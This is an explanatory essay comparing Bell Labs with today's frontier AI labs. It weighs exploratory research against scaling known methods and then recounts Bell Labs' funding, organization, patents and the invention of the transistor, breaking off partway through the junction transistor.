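# Bell Labs as a model for AI labs, and the balance between exploratory research and scaling known methods

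## What the comparison between Bell Labs and AI labs claims

Bell Labs (Bell Telephone Laboratories) was the research and engineering arm of the American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T), which ran most of the US telephone network as a monopoly. AT&T set it up in 1925 and kept it in that form until 1984, when an antitrust settlement broke up the company. In those years its staff invented the transistor, developed information theory, and designed a lot of ordinary telephone equipment. A frontier lab is a company or division that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. The usual examples are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which is a division of Google.

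Bell Labs paid some of its staff to pursue questions with no promised payoff while their colleagues kept the phones working. AI companies have a method that improves when they spend more on it, which gives them a good reason to spend on little else. The comparison is about whether they can afford to explore as well, and whether it matters if they don't.

### Risk and purpose

Exploratory research is work on methods or questions that has an unknown payoff and may fail entirely. Scaling known methods means getting better results from an established technique by adding computing power, data or engineering effort. The terms describe how much risk a project carries.

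Two older terms classify projects by their purpose. Basic research aims at understanding, with no product specified in advance, while applied research and development aims at a stated use and includes the engineering that turns an idea into a working product.

Exploratory research and basic research are different things. AT&T's work on the transistor was applied, because the company wanted a replacement for the fragile vacuum tubes that amplified telephone signals. It was also exploratory, because nobody knew whether a piece of solid material could do the job. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues, then mostly at OpenAI, did basic research by scaling a known method. They trained many language models of one familiar design, from tiny to large, to learn how a model's error depends on its size.

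US science policy long assumed that basic research leads to applied research and then to development, a sequence the wartime science adviser Vannevar Bush laid out in 1945. In a report to the US president in *Science*, Michael Kratsios (2026), who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, argues that this "linear model" no longer holds. He borrows a category from the political scientist Donald Stokes for research that seeks fundamental understanding with a practical use in mind, and places both the transistor and Claude Shannon's information theory in it. This makes exploration hard to measure, because official statistics sort research spending by purpose, while the argument about AI companies is about risk.

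### How a language model is made, and what scaling buys

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. Developers build one in two main stages. In pre-training, they run a very large amount of text through the network. For each fragment of text, the network computes a probability for every possible next fragment, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make the actual next fragment more probable. In reinforcement learning, developers give the model a problem, let it attempt a solution, which may take many thousands of steps, and grade the result. They then use the grade to make the steps of good attempts more likely.

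A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, data and compute (the computing power that goes into it). Kaplan and colleagues found that for pre-training, with the model's size well matched to the budget, the relationship was close to a simple power law:

L = (C₀ / C)^0.05

Here L is the error, meaning how improbable the model found the text that actually came next, averaged over many fragments. C is the compute, and C₀ is a constant that depends on the recipe. Multiply the compute by ten and the error shrinks by a factor of 10^0.05, or about 11%. Another tenfold increase takes 11% off what remains. To halve the error a developer needs 2^20 times the compute, which is roughly a million. (Later fits add a floor that no amount of compute removes, because some of what people write is unpredictable.)

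These costs are high, but a company can know them before it buys the hardware. The formula predicts only average error on text, but a model's usefulness at a particular job can rise faster or slower than that error falls. The formula also describes the results of scaling only one recipe, and a better recipe would follow a different curve.

### Who wants a new Bell Labs

In late 2025 a newsletter writer at Quartz reported that Sam Altman, Mark Zuckerberg, Jeff Bezos and the Trump administration all wanted to recreate Bell Labs. Most of them do not seem to have made the comparison themselves.

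Altman's link to Bell Labs is the most explicit. The OpenAI chief and Masayoshi Son of SoftBank back Episteme, a San Francisco company whose founding statement names Bell Labs, the Institute for Advanced Study and Xerox PARC as inspirations. Its founders hire scientists whose ideas have languished elsewhere, support them from first idea to commercial product, and put them under one roof so that people from different fields run into each other. They blame universities for avoiding risk and industry for shelving whatever doesn't lift quarterly profits. The fields they list are physics, biology and engineering, with examples such as fusion and computational neuroscience, but not new ways of training AI models. So the Bell Labs-style organization that Altman backs is outside OpenAI and works mainly on other things. The journalist Adam Rogers was doubtful even about this more limited effort, writing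 in the journal *Science* that history shows freeing research from bureaucracy is "a tall task" (*Bell Labs 2.0?*, Rogers 2026).

Zuckerberg's project is Biohub, a nonprofit that he runs with Priscilla Chan. Biohub (2025) announced in November that it would combine frontier AI with frontier biology. Zuckerberg and Chan's letter, *An update from our founders*, describes a large computing cluster, big datasets of human cells and a plan to build "virtual cells". It does not mention Bell Labs. When Biohub committed $500 million to the plan in April 2026, Axios' *Zuckerberg-backed Biohub bets $500M on AI biology* (2026) summarized it as a bet that more data and compute will produce more useful models, which is the scaling argument applied to biology.

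Prometheus, the company led by Jeff Bezos and Vik Bajaj, is another case of exploratory work with a stated use, though Bezos did not bring up Bell Labs either when the two described the company in CNBC's *Prometheus Co-Founders and Co-CEOs Jeff Bezos and Vik Bajaj Speak* (2026). At the time, Prometheus had about 150 people and was raising $12 billion to build AI tools that speed up the design and manufacture of things like jet engines. Its purpose is highly applied, and Bezos names the engineer as the customer. But Bajaj says the work has required new approaches because nobody designs an engine through words alone, and Bezos concedes that success is "not a done deal".

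The government's version relies on independent teams with set goals. The NSF (the National Science Foundation, which funds much of US academic science) announced in May 2026 that it would put $1.5 billion over a decade into "X-Labs", teams that work on set scientific challenges and receive money as they reach milestones. The first topics are scientific instruments and quantum hardware. Paying by milestone suits teams with a defined goal better than it suits open-ended research. Kratsios presents corporate labs as a source of great inventions, citing the transistor alongside Google's transformer, the network design behind modern language models. But a table in the same report rates corporate labs as less suited to curiosity-driven research, and Kratsios judges, without giving figures, that companies have less incentive than academics to pursue next-generation algorithms. If that judgement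 is right, it is a reason to doubt that frontier labs will take on the role of Bell Labs unprompted.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Rebuild Corporate Research for a Stronger American Future* calls for a "Bell Labs X" in which research starts from real-world problems without being confined by them. It proposes that public-private partnerships support this work, as a monopoly once did. *The Next Bell Labs*, an essay on the blog Distressed Scientists, argues that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the most plausible hosts for a laboratory of that breadth because they control compute, the scarce input of the age, much as AT&T controlled the telephone network. Its main proposal is a standing rule that reserves 15% of the computing hours in a designated budget for exploration. The essay also concedes an obvious weakness, which is that AT&T had regulated returns, while AI companies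 face competition and depend on investor sentiment.

### The case for research and the case for scale

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs his own research-first company, argued for exploration in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He called roughly 2012 to 2020 an age of research, when people tinkered and looked for interesting results, and roughly 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, which began with the arrival of scaling laws and OpenAI's large language model GPT-3. He said companies loved scaling because it was a very low-risk way to invest. Managers knew that more data and compute would produce something, but they had no such assurance when they told researchers to go and discover something. As a result, he said, everyone ended up doing the same thing.

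Sutskever gives two reasons why the age of scaling should end. Pre-training will run out of data, and compute is now so large that another hundredfold increase would make a difference but not transform everything. The second reason is a forecast, and his company depends on it. Sutskever does not claim that scaling stopped in 2025; the interview describes companies moving from scaling pre-training to scaling reinforcement learning. Patel pointed out there that pre-training had a clean power law connecting inputs to error, and asked what relationship should replace it. Sutskever offered no formula and said the better question was whether a company was using its compute most productively.

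The classic statement on the other side is "The Bitter Lesson", a short 2019 essay by Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. Sutton finds the same pattern several times in seventy years of AI research. Researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a program, which is satisfying and helps at first. Then computation gets cheaper, as it has for decades, and a general method that can use more of it overtakes the handcrafted one. In chess, programs that searched huge numbers of positions beat programs built around human strategy. Something similar happened in Go, in computer vision, and in speech recognition, where statistical methods displaced hand-written knowledge of words and the vocal tract. Sutton concludes that search and learning are the two families of method that seem to scale without limit.

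Sutton's essay advises researchers to explore ideas that will still improve when compute is a thousand times cheaper. People often quote it as an argument for buying more computers, which is a stretch, because somebody had to invent the general methods that won, and for years it was far from clear that they would. Sutton has since criticised language models for relying too heavily on human text, while Sutskever expects the new age of research to happen on very big computers, so their positions are less opposed than the slogans suggest. People who run AI companies, at least, disagree about whether ideas or compute are scarce at the moment. If ideas are scarce, a company that puts everything into its current methods is wasting money. If compute is scarce, a company that diverts a large share of it to speculative research falls behind, and may find that its cleverest ideas stop mattering when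 models are next scaled up.

### Three claims to test

The statement "AI companies should be more like Bell Labs" combines three claims, any of which could be false even if the others are true.

1. Bell Labs produced so much because of its mix of exploratory research and engineering.
2. Large AI companies can reproduce the conditions that kept that mix going.
3. The balance between exploring and scaling changes how fast new methods arrive.

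The first claim is that Bell Labs' mix of research caused its output, but other factors could also explain that output. Bell Labs had a secure income, a large share of the country's best physicists and engineers, and the luck to be working on electronics when the field was young. Its admirers also remember the transistor better than the projects that failed. Showing that Bell Labs had both the mix and the output therefore doesn't establish that one caused the other.

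Pessimists about funding argue that Bell Labs' money came from a monopoly, and that nobody would choose to recreate one for the sake of its laboratory. The Quartz writer adds that moving fast and maximising shareholder value, the habits that made today's technology founders rich, made such research impossible at AT&T, IBM and Xerox. Optimists argue that public money or control of scarce compute can replace telephone revenue.

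The third claim matters most for AI, and it could be false even if the first two are true. If frontier labs neglect exploration, universities and small companies may do it instead, and the field as a whole would lose little. New ideas may also be plentiful and the compute to test them scarce, in which case no one could discover which ideas work without the money spent on scaling.

Testing this claim requires some agreement on what counts as a new method. Here, it means a change in how people build or train models that produces results the previous technique would not have produced at an affordable price, even with more compute, data or engineering effort. The transformer and the use of reinforcement learning to train models to reason through problems at length both qualify, but a bigger model of the same design does not.

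The word "affordable" is somewhat vague, as an example from the Patel interview shows. A value function estimates, partway through an attempt, whether the attempt is going well, so that training need not wait for the final grade. Sutskever expects it to make reinforcement learning more efficient, but also says that anything it can do is possible without it, only more slowly. It is therefore unclear whether it counts as a new method. In the formula above, a trick that reaches the same error with a third of the compute lowers C₀ and has the same effect as tripling the hardware. Raising the exponent from 0.05 to 0.06, by contrast, would reduce the increase in compute needed to halve the error from about a millionfold to about a hundred-thousandfold, and the advantage would keep growing with scale.

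The threshold for what counts as a new method also determines what kind of evidence is available. New methods are numerous enough for statistics if every efficiency gain counts, but only a handful appear in a decade if the threshold is a change as large as the transformer. In that case, there is little evidence beyond the history of each one.

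## Company records of how Bell Labs was funded and run

Readers need to know what Bell Labs' mix of exploratory research and engineering was, who paid for it and who decided what people worked on before they can judge whether the lab owed its output to that mix. AT&T and its staff left plenty of material on this, including a handbook for new managers, lectures by a president of the laboratory, and memoirs by people who worked there. Nearly all of it comes from insiders who were proud of the place, but it includes enough numbers on money and structure for readers to check one account against another.

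### From the phone bill to the laboratory

In 1964 the Bell System consisted of AT&T and its affiliates: 23 local telephone companies, the manufacturer Western Electric, and Bell Labs, which AT&T and Western Electric owned equally. Western Electric's handbook for new managers, Iardella's *Western Electric and the Bell System* (1964), describes how Bell Labs was funded.

1. Subscribers paid their bills to the local telephone company.
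2. The local company paid AT&T 1% of its operating revenue under a "license contract", a name left over from the days when local firms rented the right to use Bell's patents.
3. AT&T paid Bell Labs for research, for the earliest stage of development, and for systems engineering (the work of deciding which new systems to build).
4. Western Electric paid Bell Labs to design products it could manufacture, and recovered the money when it sold equipment to the local companies.

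Bell Labs charged for its work at cost. Research got only part of the 1% fee, which also supported a headquarters staff of about 3,000 who advised the local companies on engineering, law, finance and marketing. The whole Bell System took in $5.3 billion in 1956, according to an economists' appendix quoted in the mailing-list post *Background on Bell Labs and impact on patents produced after 1956 consent*. A 1% fee on that would have come to roughly $50 million.

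AT&T could count on this money because of the way governments regulated telephone prices. State commissions set local rates, and a federal commission set interstate ones. In the textbook version of such regulation, a company may collect

R = E + rB

where R is its total revenue, E its operating expenses, B the value of its plant, and r the rate of return the regulator allows. The license fee was part of E, so once a regulator accepted it, subscribers repaid it dollar for dollar. The cost of product design took a slower route. It went into the price of Western Electric's equipment, the equipment went into B, and subscribers paid for it over its working life with a return on top.

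A company with competitors can also include the cost of research in its prices, but a rival that does no research can then undercut it. Most Bell subscribers had no other telephone company to switch to. Regulators could still refuse to allow a cost in the rates, and AT&T kept accountants who advised the local companies on license-contract costs and rate cases.

In the mid-1960s, the Bell System spent about 2.8% of its revenue on research and development of all kinds and about 0.3% on research alone, or about 28 cents and 3 cents of a $10 phone bill. Noll reports these percentages in *Memories* (2015), his account of working at Bell Labs in that decade.

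Noll counts over 14,000 Bell Labs employees in 1965 and over 24,000 in 1981. The journalist Jon Gertner, who wrote the Bell Labs history *The Idea Factory* (2012), puts its budget in the early 1980s at $2 billion a year, or about $7 billion in today's money (*What the Legendary Bell Labs Can Teach Us About Innovation*, 2026). Noll estimates that research took about 12% of the budget. If that share still held in the early 1980s, research cost about $240 million a year.

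The income was steady even in the Depression, but managers still had to fight for the laboratory's share. Mervin Kelly, a physicist who became director of research in 1936 and was president of Bell Labs from 1951 to 1959, twice handed AT&T's president his resignation because he thought important work was underfunded. He got the money both times, according to *Mervin Joe Kelly* (1975) by John Pierce, who spent 35 years at Bell Labs as a researcher and manager.

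### Kelly's division of labor

Kelly described the organization in a 1950 lecture to the Royal Society in London, "The Bell Telephone Laboratories: an example of an institute of creative technology". He divided the work into three parts, and Pierce quotes his descriptions of them at length. The staff shares in the table are Iardella's figures from 1964.

| Part | Work | Who paid | Share of technical staff, 1964 |
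|---|---|---|---|
| Research and fundamental development | New knowledge, new materials, first working versions of new devices | AT&T | About 12% (research departments only) |
| Systems engineering | Choosing new systems and setting their cost and performance targets | AT&T | About 17% |
| Specific development and design | Laboratory model, field-tested model, final design for the factory | Western Electric | About 70% |

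The only share that Pierce quotes from Kelly himself is about 10% for systems engineering, so that department had probably grown by 1964.

Kelly's main distinction was between work that managers could schedule and work that they could not. This is close to the distinction between exploratory research and everything else. He counted fundamental development, like research, as work that could not be scheduled, because nobody could predict when or whether a device based on really new ideas would work. After the invention of the transistor, for instance, Kelly's managers set up a fundamental development group to learn how to make and use transistors, so that the scientists could go back to research.

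Research was a small part of Bell Labs by any count. Noll puts about 6% of all employees in the formal Research Area, which would have been about 840 people in 1965. His figure is compatible with Iardella's 12% of technical staff if technical staff were about half of all employees. The writer Eric Gilliam found estimates from 7% to 18%, depending on the year and the manager giving the estimate (Gilliam's *How did places like Bell Labs know how to ask the right questions?*, 2023). The estimates vary partly because development departments also did research.

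Kelly wrote that any firm with 50 or more professional staff could copy the proportion, putting 10% of them on basic research, and make it pay. *The Next Bell Labs* proposes a 15% rule, which is in the same range to the extent that computing hours can be compared with salaries.

### Systems engineering

A national telephone network has more technical problems than any researcher could track. A few lead to new physics, but many more concern cable sheaths, switches or billing. The systems engineers' job was to know both the network and the laboratory.

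Kelly recruited the systems engineers from research, development and telephone operations. They talked regularly with the local companies' engineers, so they knew which parts wore out, what repairs cost and which technical problems were holding up service. They also followed the researchers' findings. When a new result seemed to meet a need, they worked out whether a system built on it would be practical and worth the money. If it was, they wrote the broad plan that development engineers would follow.

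AT&T had carried out studies like this for years before Kelly created a systems engineering department in 1948. He also gave the department a role in running projects after the planning stage, and some of its members took this as authority to control development.

Gilliam argues that Bell Labs' admirers overlook this department. They remember the free-roaming scientists and conclude that idle curiosity pays. In Gilliam's view, a researcher left alone may well find a useful problem but will seldom find the best one, and Bell Labs was too big to leave the matching to chance. He recommends that new research organizations hire about one systems engineer for every ten basic researchers. (Bell Labs had roughly one for one.)

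One of Gilliam's examples is a plastic that Bell chemists developed to cover telephone cables. One executive said it saved more money than Bell Labs spent on research in the whole decade. However, Gilliam does not show that a systems engineer spotted the problem the plastic solved, and much of his evidence comes from Kelly, from Pierce and from Gertner's book. Gilliam explains well how the managers thought the system worked, but his essay is weaker as independent confirmation that it worked that way.

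Kelly's favorite example was the NIKE antiaircraft missile. Before Bell Labs agreed to develop it, a systems study concluded that engineers already knew how to build everything except one piece of radar technology. Researchers worked only on that piece, and development did not start until they had solved it. Kelly said he had seen other large military projects mix research with scheduled development, hoping to save time, and that they had lost time instead. He was defending his own method and did not name those projects, so his claim is hard to check.

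### From a memo to a mobile phone network

The cellular telephone is a better-documented case, and Gilliam follows it through most of the chain. In 1947 two Bell Labs engineers, Doug Ring and Rae Young, wrote a short memo on how to serve many mobile phones with few radio frequencies. A single powerful antenna can cover a city, but each channel carries only one call at a time across the whole area. Ring and Young proposed dividing the territory into hexagonal cells with low-powered antennas. Neighboring cells would use different frequencies, and cells farther apart could share the same ones.

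The gain is easy to calculate. Suppose a city has area A, each cell has area a, and the company has S channels, which it splits into N groups so that neighbors don't interfere. The number of calls the network can carry at once is

(A / a) × (S / N)

Halving the radius of each cell cuts its area to a quarter, so the same channels carry four times as many calls across a region. Covering that region also takes four times as many cells, each with its own expensive equipment.

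The memo then went unused for almost two decades. In January 1966, engineers heard rumors that federal regulators might release more radio spectrum, and two systems engineers, Richard Frenkiel and Philip Porter, took up the memo's idea again. They had to decide how large to make the cells, how to split a cell when it filled up, and how to pass a moving caller from one antenna to the next without disturbing the call. They covered their office walls with maps and went around the country counting hills. A third systems engineer, Joel Engel, joined about a year later, at first in his spare time because his assigned project, a pager, bored him.

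Once they had a plan that looked workable and profitable, much larger teams took over. Bill Jakes's fundamental development group drove vans full of recording equipment for thousands of miles to measure how distance and obstructions affected a signal. Gerry DiPiazza's group built and tested hardware in a stripped-out trailer home near Philadelphia. Gertner writes that technicians began testing a network in Chicago in the late 1970s.

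Before the company committed large sums, the systems engineers had established that the project contained no problem likely to make it fail. Gilliam points out that it needed hundreds of engineering improvements but no great scientific discovery, so the research departments played a smaller part than Bell Labs' reputation might suggest. The planners also had modest expectations. Engel recalled that they pictured a service for businesses, with customers such as real estate agents and doctors on house calls.

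Gertner uses the same project to argue that a monopoly gave Bell Labs the patience to work on an idea for decades. This is true, but the engineers spent much of that time waiting for permission to use the airwaves, so the thirty-year interval reflects regulation as much as patience.

### Hiring, pay and supervision

The first leaders of Bell Labs came largely from the University of Chicago, where the physicist Robert Millikan trained Frank Jewett (the first president), Harold Arnold (the first director of research) and Kelly, according to Invention & Technology's *What Made Bell Labs Great*. During the Depression, when universities and most companies had little money to hire, Kelly toured the country making offers. He met William Shockley at MIT, telephoned New York for approval and wanted an answer on the spot. Gertner considers this hiring one of the laboratory's most important advantages,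 because those recruits later worked on the transistor, the solar cell and the first communications satellites.

Bell Labs also trained its own staff. Most development engineers arrived with a bachelor's or master's degree, and after the Second World War Kelly decided that universities were not teaching them enough. In 1948 he started an in-house program, soon nicknamed "Kelly College", which later took in hundreds of new employees a year for master's-level courses. Some staff spent a few months at a local telephone company to see how the work was done in the field. Managers came up through the technical ranks, and Kelly liked to point out that all four of the laboratory's presidents up to his time had doctorates and had done research.

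According to Noll, pay depended on an annual ranking. Department heads in each division met to rank their professional staff by merit, arguing for their own people and sometimes against the staff of colleagues they disliked. Papers, patents, talks and internal memos all counted. A director settled the final list and divided it into eighths. Managers then compared each person's rank with their salary and gave large raises to those paid well below their rank, closing part of the gap.

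Budgets were also annual. Departments requested money item by item and lost any equipment money they hadn't spent by the end of the year. Noll remembers managers knowingly accepting empty boxes so that a department could keep its claim on money for equipment that hadn't arrived. Engineers had to share oscilloscopes, even though Bell Labs was the richest industrial laboratory in the world.

Researchers did their own laboratory work. Technicians and machinists helped, but scientists were supposed to take and interpret the data themselves so they would notice anything unexpected. This seems a sensible precaution for exploratory work, and it cost the company very little.

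### How free the researchers were

Missouri S&T's *Inventing the future at 'the idea factory'* (2025), a profile of Kelly by the university where he studied, summarizes his method as hiring the best researchers he could find and getting out of their way. Pierce, by contrast, describes a man whose temper frightened many people and who expected obedience when he gave firm orders, including on the direction of technical programs. By one account, the managers placed directly under Kelly in 1936 could withstand him and so protect everyone below them. Pierce adds that Kelly listened carefully to good scientists, remembered what they told him a year later and admitted his mistakes.

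When Pierce started, Bell Labs told him to do research on vacuum tubes and left him alone, which he later said came close to "cruel and unusual punishment" for somebody with no experience. He found useful problems by talking to colleagues and learning what they needed. He came to believe that ten people need more help finding their way for every one who needs more freedom.

James Fisk, a later president of Bell Labs, guessed that out of a thousand scientific problems, perhaps a hundred are interesting and one or two are truly rewarding both to science and to the company. Managers wanted researchers to pick those one or two themselves. They rarely assigned problems to basic researchers, but they made it clear that the work should have some bearing on communications. According to Gilliam, one firm rule was that a researcher could not refuse a colleague who asked for help. These requests brought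 practical problems into the research departments every week, some of which became research projects.

Claude Shannon, who rode a unicycle down the hallways and built chess machines, is the famous exception. Most of those stories date from after he published information theory, when his managers let him do as he pleased. Before that, he worked on codes and on aiming guns for the war effort, and advised engineers like everyone else. When he left for MIT in 1956, he wrote that he had always felt his freedom at Bell Labs was "something of a special favor". Gilliam judges that Shannon achieved little with that freedom compared with his earlier years. This is weak evidence against giving researchers freedom, because it is only one career and many mathematicians do their best work young.

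### The building and the factories

Most of the research took place at Murray Hill in New Jersey, where the first large building opened in 1941. Gertner writes that Kelly personally designed the site to spread departments apart, so that people would have to walk, meet and argue. Noll calls it a myth that anyone designed the long corridors to encourage interaction, though he arrived two decades after the architects had finished and can't speak for their intentions. He describes laboratories on both sides of a main corridor and offices in wings off it, and says that doors stayed open and people did stop to talk. Movable metal walls let managers rearrange rooms as projects changed.

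Neither writer has a way to tell whether these encounters produced inventions. Episteme's founders are relying on the more romantic account.

By 1964 Bell Labs had nearly twice as many technical staff at factories as in its research departments. Kelly had proposed in 1943 that the last stage of development take place inside Western Electric's plants, next to the engineers who would have to manufacture the result. Its factory branch laboratories, at ten sites, held a little under a third of the development staff, which works out to about 23% of all technical staff.

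Kelly insisted on keeping basic research in a separate unit, under managers who were themselves expert in research. His plan kept researchers off the production schedule but relied on systems engineers, requests for help and staff transfers to keep them in touch with production. Pierce thought the plan's success depended heavily on who was in charge. He warned that under weak leaders, researchers could drift from the company's purpose, everyone else could start ignoring them, and systems engineers could lose touch with both groups.

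### Patents and the 1956 decree

Bell Labs published many papers, and these counted toward a scientist's ranking, but the patent lawyers monitored the work closely. Every engineer and scientist wrote in a bound, numbered notebook, and a colleague had to read and sign any entry that might be patentable. By 1965 the staff were receiving about one patent a day.

AT&T did not have those inventions to itself. The US government sued AT&T and Western Electric for antitrust violations in 1949, and the parties settled on January 24, 1956, with a consent decree, a court order that both sides agree to. The court heard no testimony and decided no question of fact, as the judge who later interpreted the decree explained in *United States v. Western Elec. Co., Inc* (Biunno 1981).

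Many people believe that the decree made AT&T spend a minimum amount on research in exchange for keeping its monopoly. Iardella's handbook reprints the full text, and none of its seventeen sections sets an amount, a percentage or a target for research. The word "research" comes up only in clauses about patents, mainly to define whose inventions the decree covers. Its main requirements were these:

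- AT&T could engage only in communications services whose prices regulators controlled, apart from government work and a few other exceptions. One exception allowed experiments to develop new services of that kind.
- Western Electric had three years to stop making equipment of types that the Bell System did not use, again with an exception for government work.
- Both companies had to license their patents, existing and future, to anyone who applied. Older patents were free of royalties for nearly everyone, while General Electric, RCA and Westinghouse had to offer the same terms in return. For newer patents AT&T could charge a reasonable royalty, and it could ask applicants for licenses to their own communications patents.
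- American licensees could also obtain manufacturing drawings and specifications for Western Electric's telephone equipment, at a reasonable charge.

If anything, these terms gave AT&T a reason to do less research outside telephony, since it could not sell the products and had to license the patents to companies that could. Measuring the effect on other companies requires patent statistics.

Regulation allowed AT&T to recover what it spent on research, but doesn't explain why it chose to spend so much. Gertner notes that nothing forced Kelly's generation to fund solid-state physics or Shannon's mathematics, and that telephone companies in other countries didn't fund such work. John Mayo, a later president of Bell Labs, told him that one could only speculate about why Kelly's generation did. Mayo thought they probably understood that competitors might use the results against AT&T, which is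 what happened.

### Which practices mattered

Kelly called basic research the foundation of all technological advance, but Narayanamurti and Tsao, in *Three Common Misconceptions About the Nature and Nurture of Research* (2022), consider it a mistake to read his three-part plan as an example of the "linear model" that Kratsios rejects. They list it first among three mistakes that people who want to bring back Bell Labs can easily make.

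Sometimes the science came before the invention. Charles Townes and Arthur Schawlow could hardly have invented the laser without existing physics about how atoms emit light. But the transistor and its explanation arrived almost together in 1947. After that, each generation of transistors gave physicists new effects to explain, and their explanations, including some wrong ones, guided the design of the next.

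Other company sources support these points. Iardella's handbook says that feedback from manufacturing often influenced what researchers chose to study. In 1950, the year of Kelly's lecture, AT&T's president, Leroy Wilson, told the staff in the *Bell Laboratories Record* that "the service idea comes before the technology". A company that copied Kelly's chart without this feedback to researchers would not be copying how Bell Labs worked.

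It is much harder to say which practices produced the inventions. Gertner's book, as *Physics World* quotes it, credits creative environments with a rich exchange of ideas, and ranks them well above competition as a source of new insights. His 2026 article suggests that the "ultimate secret" may have been that Bell Labs belonged to a very profitable monopoly with its own factories and network. Both could be right, but Bell Labs had the money, the hiring, the factories and the conversation all at once, so a history of one laboratory can't separate their effects. Memoirs and managers' lectures have the same limitation, and their authors also had reason to credit the practices they had designed or enjoyed.

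Kelly's systems engineering department, his training program and the 1956 decree cannot have caused the invention of the transistor in December 1947, because they all came later. Kelly set up the department and the program in 1948, although AT&T had done some systems studies since before 1934. The Depression hiring, the steady income and the first Murray Hill building all came early enough to have helped.

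Bell Labs can be roughly compared with other companies' laboratories. Gilliam reports that General Electric and DuPont had jobs much like systems engineering under other names, and Narayanamurti and Tsao list both companies, along with IBM and Xerox PARC, among the great laboratories that shared many of Bell Labs' characteristics. None of them was funded by telephone bills, so this kind of research could be done well without a regulated telephone monopoly. The monopoly may still have been necessary to do it on Bell Labs' scale for half a century.

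Pierce, who had seen more of Bell Labs than most, was inclined to credit its funding for its success. He wrote that Kelly had enjoyed far more favorable circumstances than a manufacturer whose sales go up and down, and that Kelly may therefore have overestimated the amount of research that industry would do in the future.

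## Project histories of what Bell Labs invented and missed

Kelly's plan for Bell Labs set out where exploratory research should happen. Histories of individual projects show who chose the work, whether anyone knew it would succeed, and what AT&T did with the result. The transistor is the best documented of these projects because historians can check its inventors' notebooks.

### The search for a solid amplifier

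Kelly wanted to replace two components that the telephone network used in huge numbers. Relays, the electromagnetic switches that connected calls, were slow. Vacuum tubes, the amplifiers, wore out and used a lot of power. Ross, who was president of Bell Labs from 1979 to 1991, writes in *The Foundation of the Silicon Age* that Kelly had warned for years that these faults would eventually limit telephony. Kelly had run the vacuum-tube department, and at first he saw little use in solid-state physics. According to PBS's *Mervin Kelly* (1999), he began to change his mind in the late 1930s, after spending hundreds of thousands of dollars on better tubes with little progress. Poor returns from scaling a known method helped start the exploratory work in solid-state physics.

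In 1938 Kelly grouped Shockley with a few others and let them pick their own problems in semiconductors. These are materials, such as silicon and germanium, that conduct electricity poorly unless they are heated, exposed to light or contain traces of impurities. According to Invention & Technology, Kelly told his superiors in 1940 that such research would not bring immediate results. Semiconductor devices already existed, but engineers built them by rule of thumb. They made some with copper from one particular mine because it worked best, and Kelly admitted that nobody knew why.

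The war interrupted this group's work but also gave it better materials. Radar receivers needed crystal detectors, so teams at Bell Labs, Purdue University and elsewhere learned to make fairly pure silicon and germanium. This was applied work directed by military needs. Pierce thought that without it nobody would have had "a ghost of a chance" of making a transistor.

In the summer of 1945 Kelly reorganized physical research around solids and put Shockley and the chemist Stanley Morgan in charge of the new department. Bardeen and Shockley later described their purpose differently in Nobel lectures given on the same day. Bardeen (1956), in *Semiconductor research leading to the point contact transistor*, said the aim was to understand semiconductors as completely as possible, based on atomic theory. Shockley (1956), in *Transistor technology evokes new physics*, said that the wish for useful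 devices had strongly influenced his choice of projects and had not made the research worse. The accounts are compatible because Kelly chose the field to get a device, Shockley proposed one, and the group had a lot of freedom in what to study when his design failed.

### A failed design and a change of subject

Shockley's proposal of April 1945 was the field-effect transistor. A thin film of semiconductor lies beside a metal plate, and a voltage on the plate draws extra electrons into the film, so that it conducts better. A small signal on the plate should then control a larger current through the film. For a square piece of film, the change in conductance is

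ΔG = e × μ × ΔN × (1 − f)

where e is the charge of an electron, μ is how easily electrons move through the film, ΔN is the number of extra electrons per unit of area, and f is the fraction of them that get stuck. Shockley's calculation in effect took f to be zero, and it predicted useful amplification. Every test failed.

John Bardeen, a theorist who joined in October 1945, had an explanation by the following March. He proposed that electrons were trapped in "surface states" on the semiconductor, which put f, the trapped fraction, close to one. Fewer than one trap for every hundred surface atoms would be enough to shield the interior. Later measurements showed a second problem, which was very low mobility (μ) in the films that Shockley's colleagues had used.

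The group then stopped trying to build the amplifier and studied surfaces. The researchers chose this exploratory, basic research themselves. Shockley mostly worked on defects in crystals instead.

### November and December 1947

*Minority Carriers and the First Two Transistors* (Riordan and Hoddeson, 1997) reconstructs what happened next from the notebooks. On November 17 the experimentalist Walter Brattain, following a suggestion from the chemist Robert Gibney, found that a conducting liquid on the surface let the electric field through. Four days later he and Bardeen had a field-effect amplifier made from silicon, a metal point and a drop of liquid, but it worked only for slowly changing signals. On December 8 they switched to a type of germanium that Purdue had developed, and the device multiplied the signal's power 330 times.

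The liquid made the device slow, so Brattain tried to replace it with a spot of gold on a thin insulating layer of oxide. He prepared the surface incorrectly, and the gold touched the germanium directly. On December 15 the two men found that a positive voltage on the gold increased the current at a nearby metal point, the reverse of what they had expected. They concluded that the gold was feeding "holes" into the germanium. A hole is a place where an electron is missing, and it moves through the crystal like a positive charge.

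Bardeen thought that two contacts very close together would amplify by this new mechanism. Brattain wrapped gold foil around a plastic wedge, slit the foil along the edge and pressed the wedge onto the germanium with a spring. The device, the point-contact transistor, worked on December 16, and the team demonstrated it to executives a week later. Bardeen and Brattain had chosen these experiments themselves, often from one day to the next, and ended up using a principle that nobody had anticipated when the program began.

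Physicists at Purdue came close to the same discovery. Ralph Bray, a graduate student there, noticed early in 1947 that germanium near a metal contact conducted far better than theory allowed, but he couldn't explain it. In January 1948, while Bell Labs was still keeping its invention secret, his colleague Seymour Benzer told Brattain that somebody ought to put a second contact close to the first. Brattain agreed that it might be a good experiment and walked away. Bray (1997) later looked into why Bell Labs had invented the transistor first. One difference was that Bardeen and Brattain had spent two years in a group that wanted an amplifier. In 1948 Herbert Mataré and Heinrich Welker, working for a Westinghouse subsidiary in France, independently built a very similar device, so the transistor would probably have been invented soon even without Bell Labs.

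### From a laboratory device to a product

Shockley was upset that he had no share in the invention. He worked on a version of his own in a Chicago hotel room on New Year's Eve, and at home on January 23, 1948 he wrote down the design that mattered, the junction transistor. It is a sandwich of three layers. In one version the outer layers have surplus electrons and the thin middle layer has surplus holes, which creates a barrier between them. A voltage V on the middle layer lowers the barrier, and at room temperature the current that crosses is roughly

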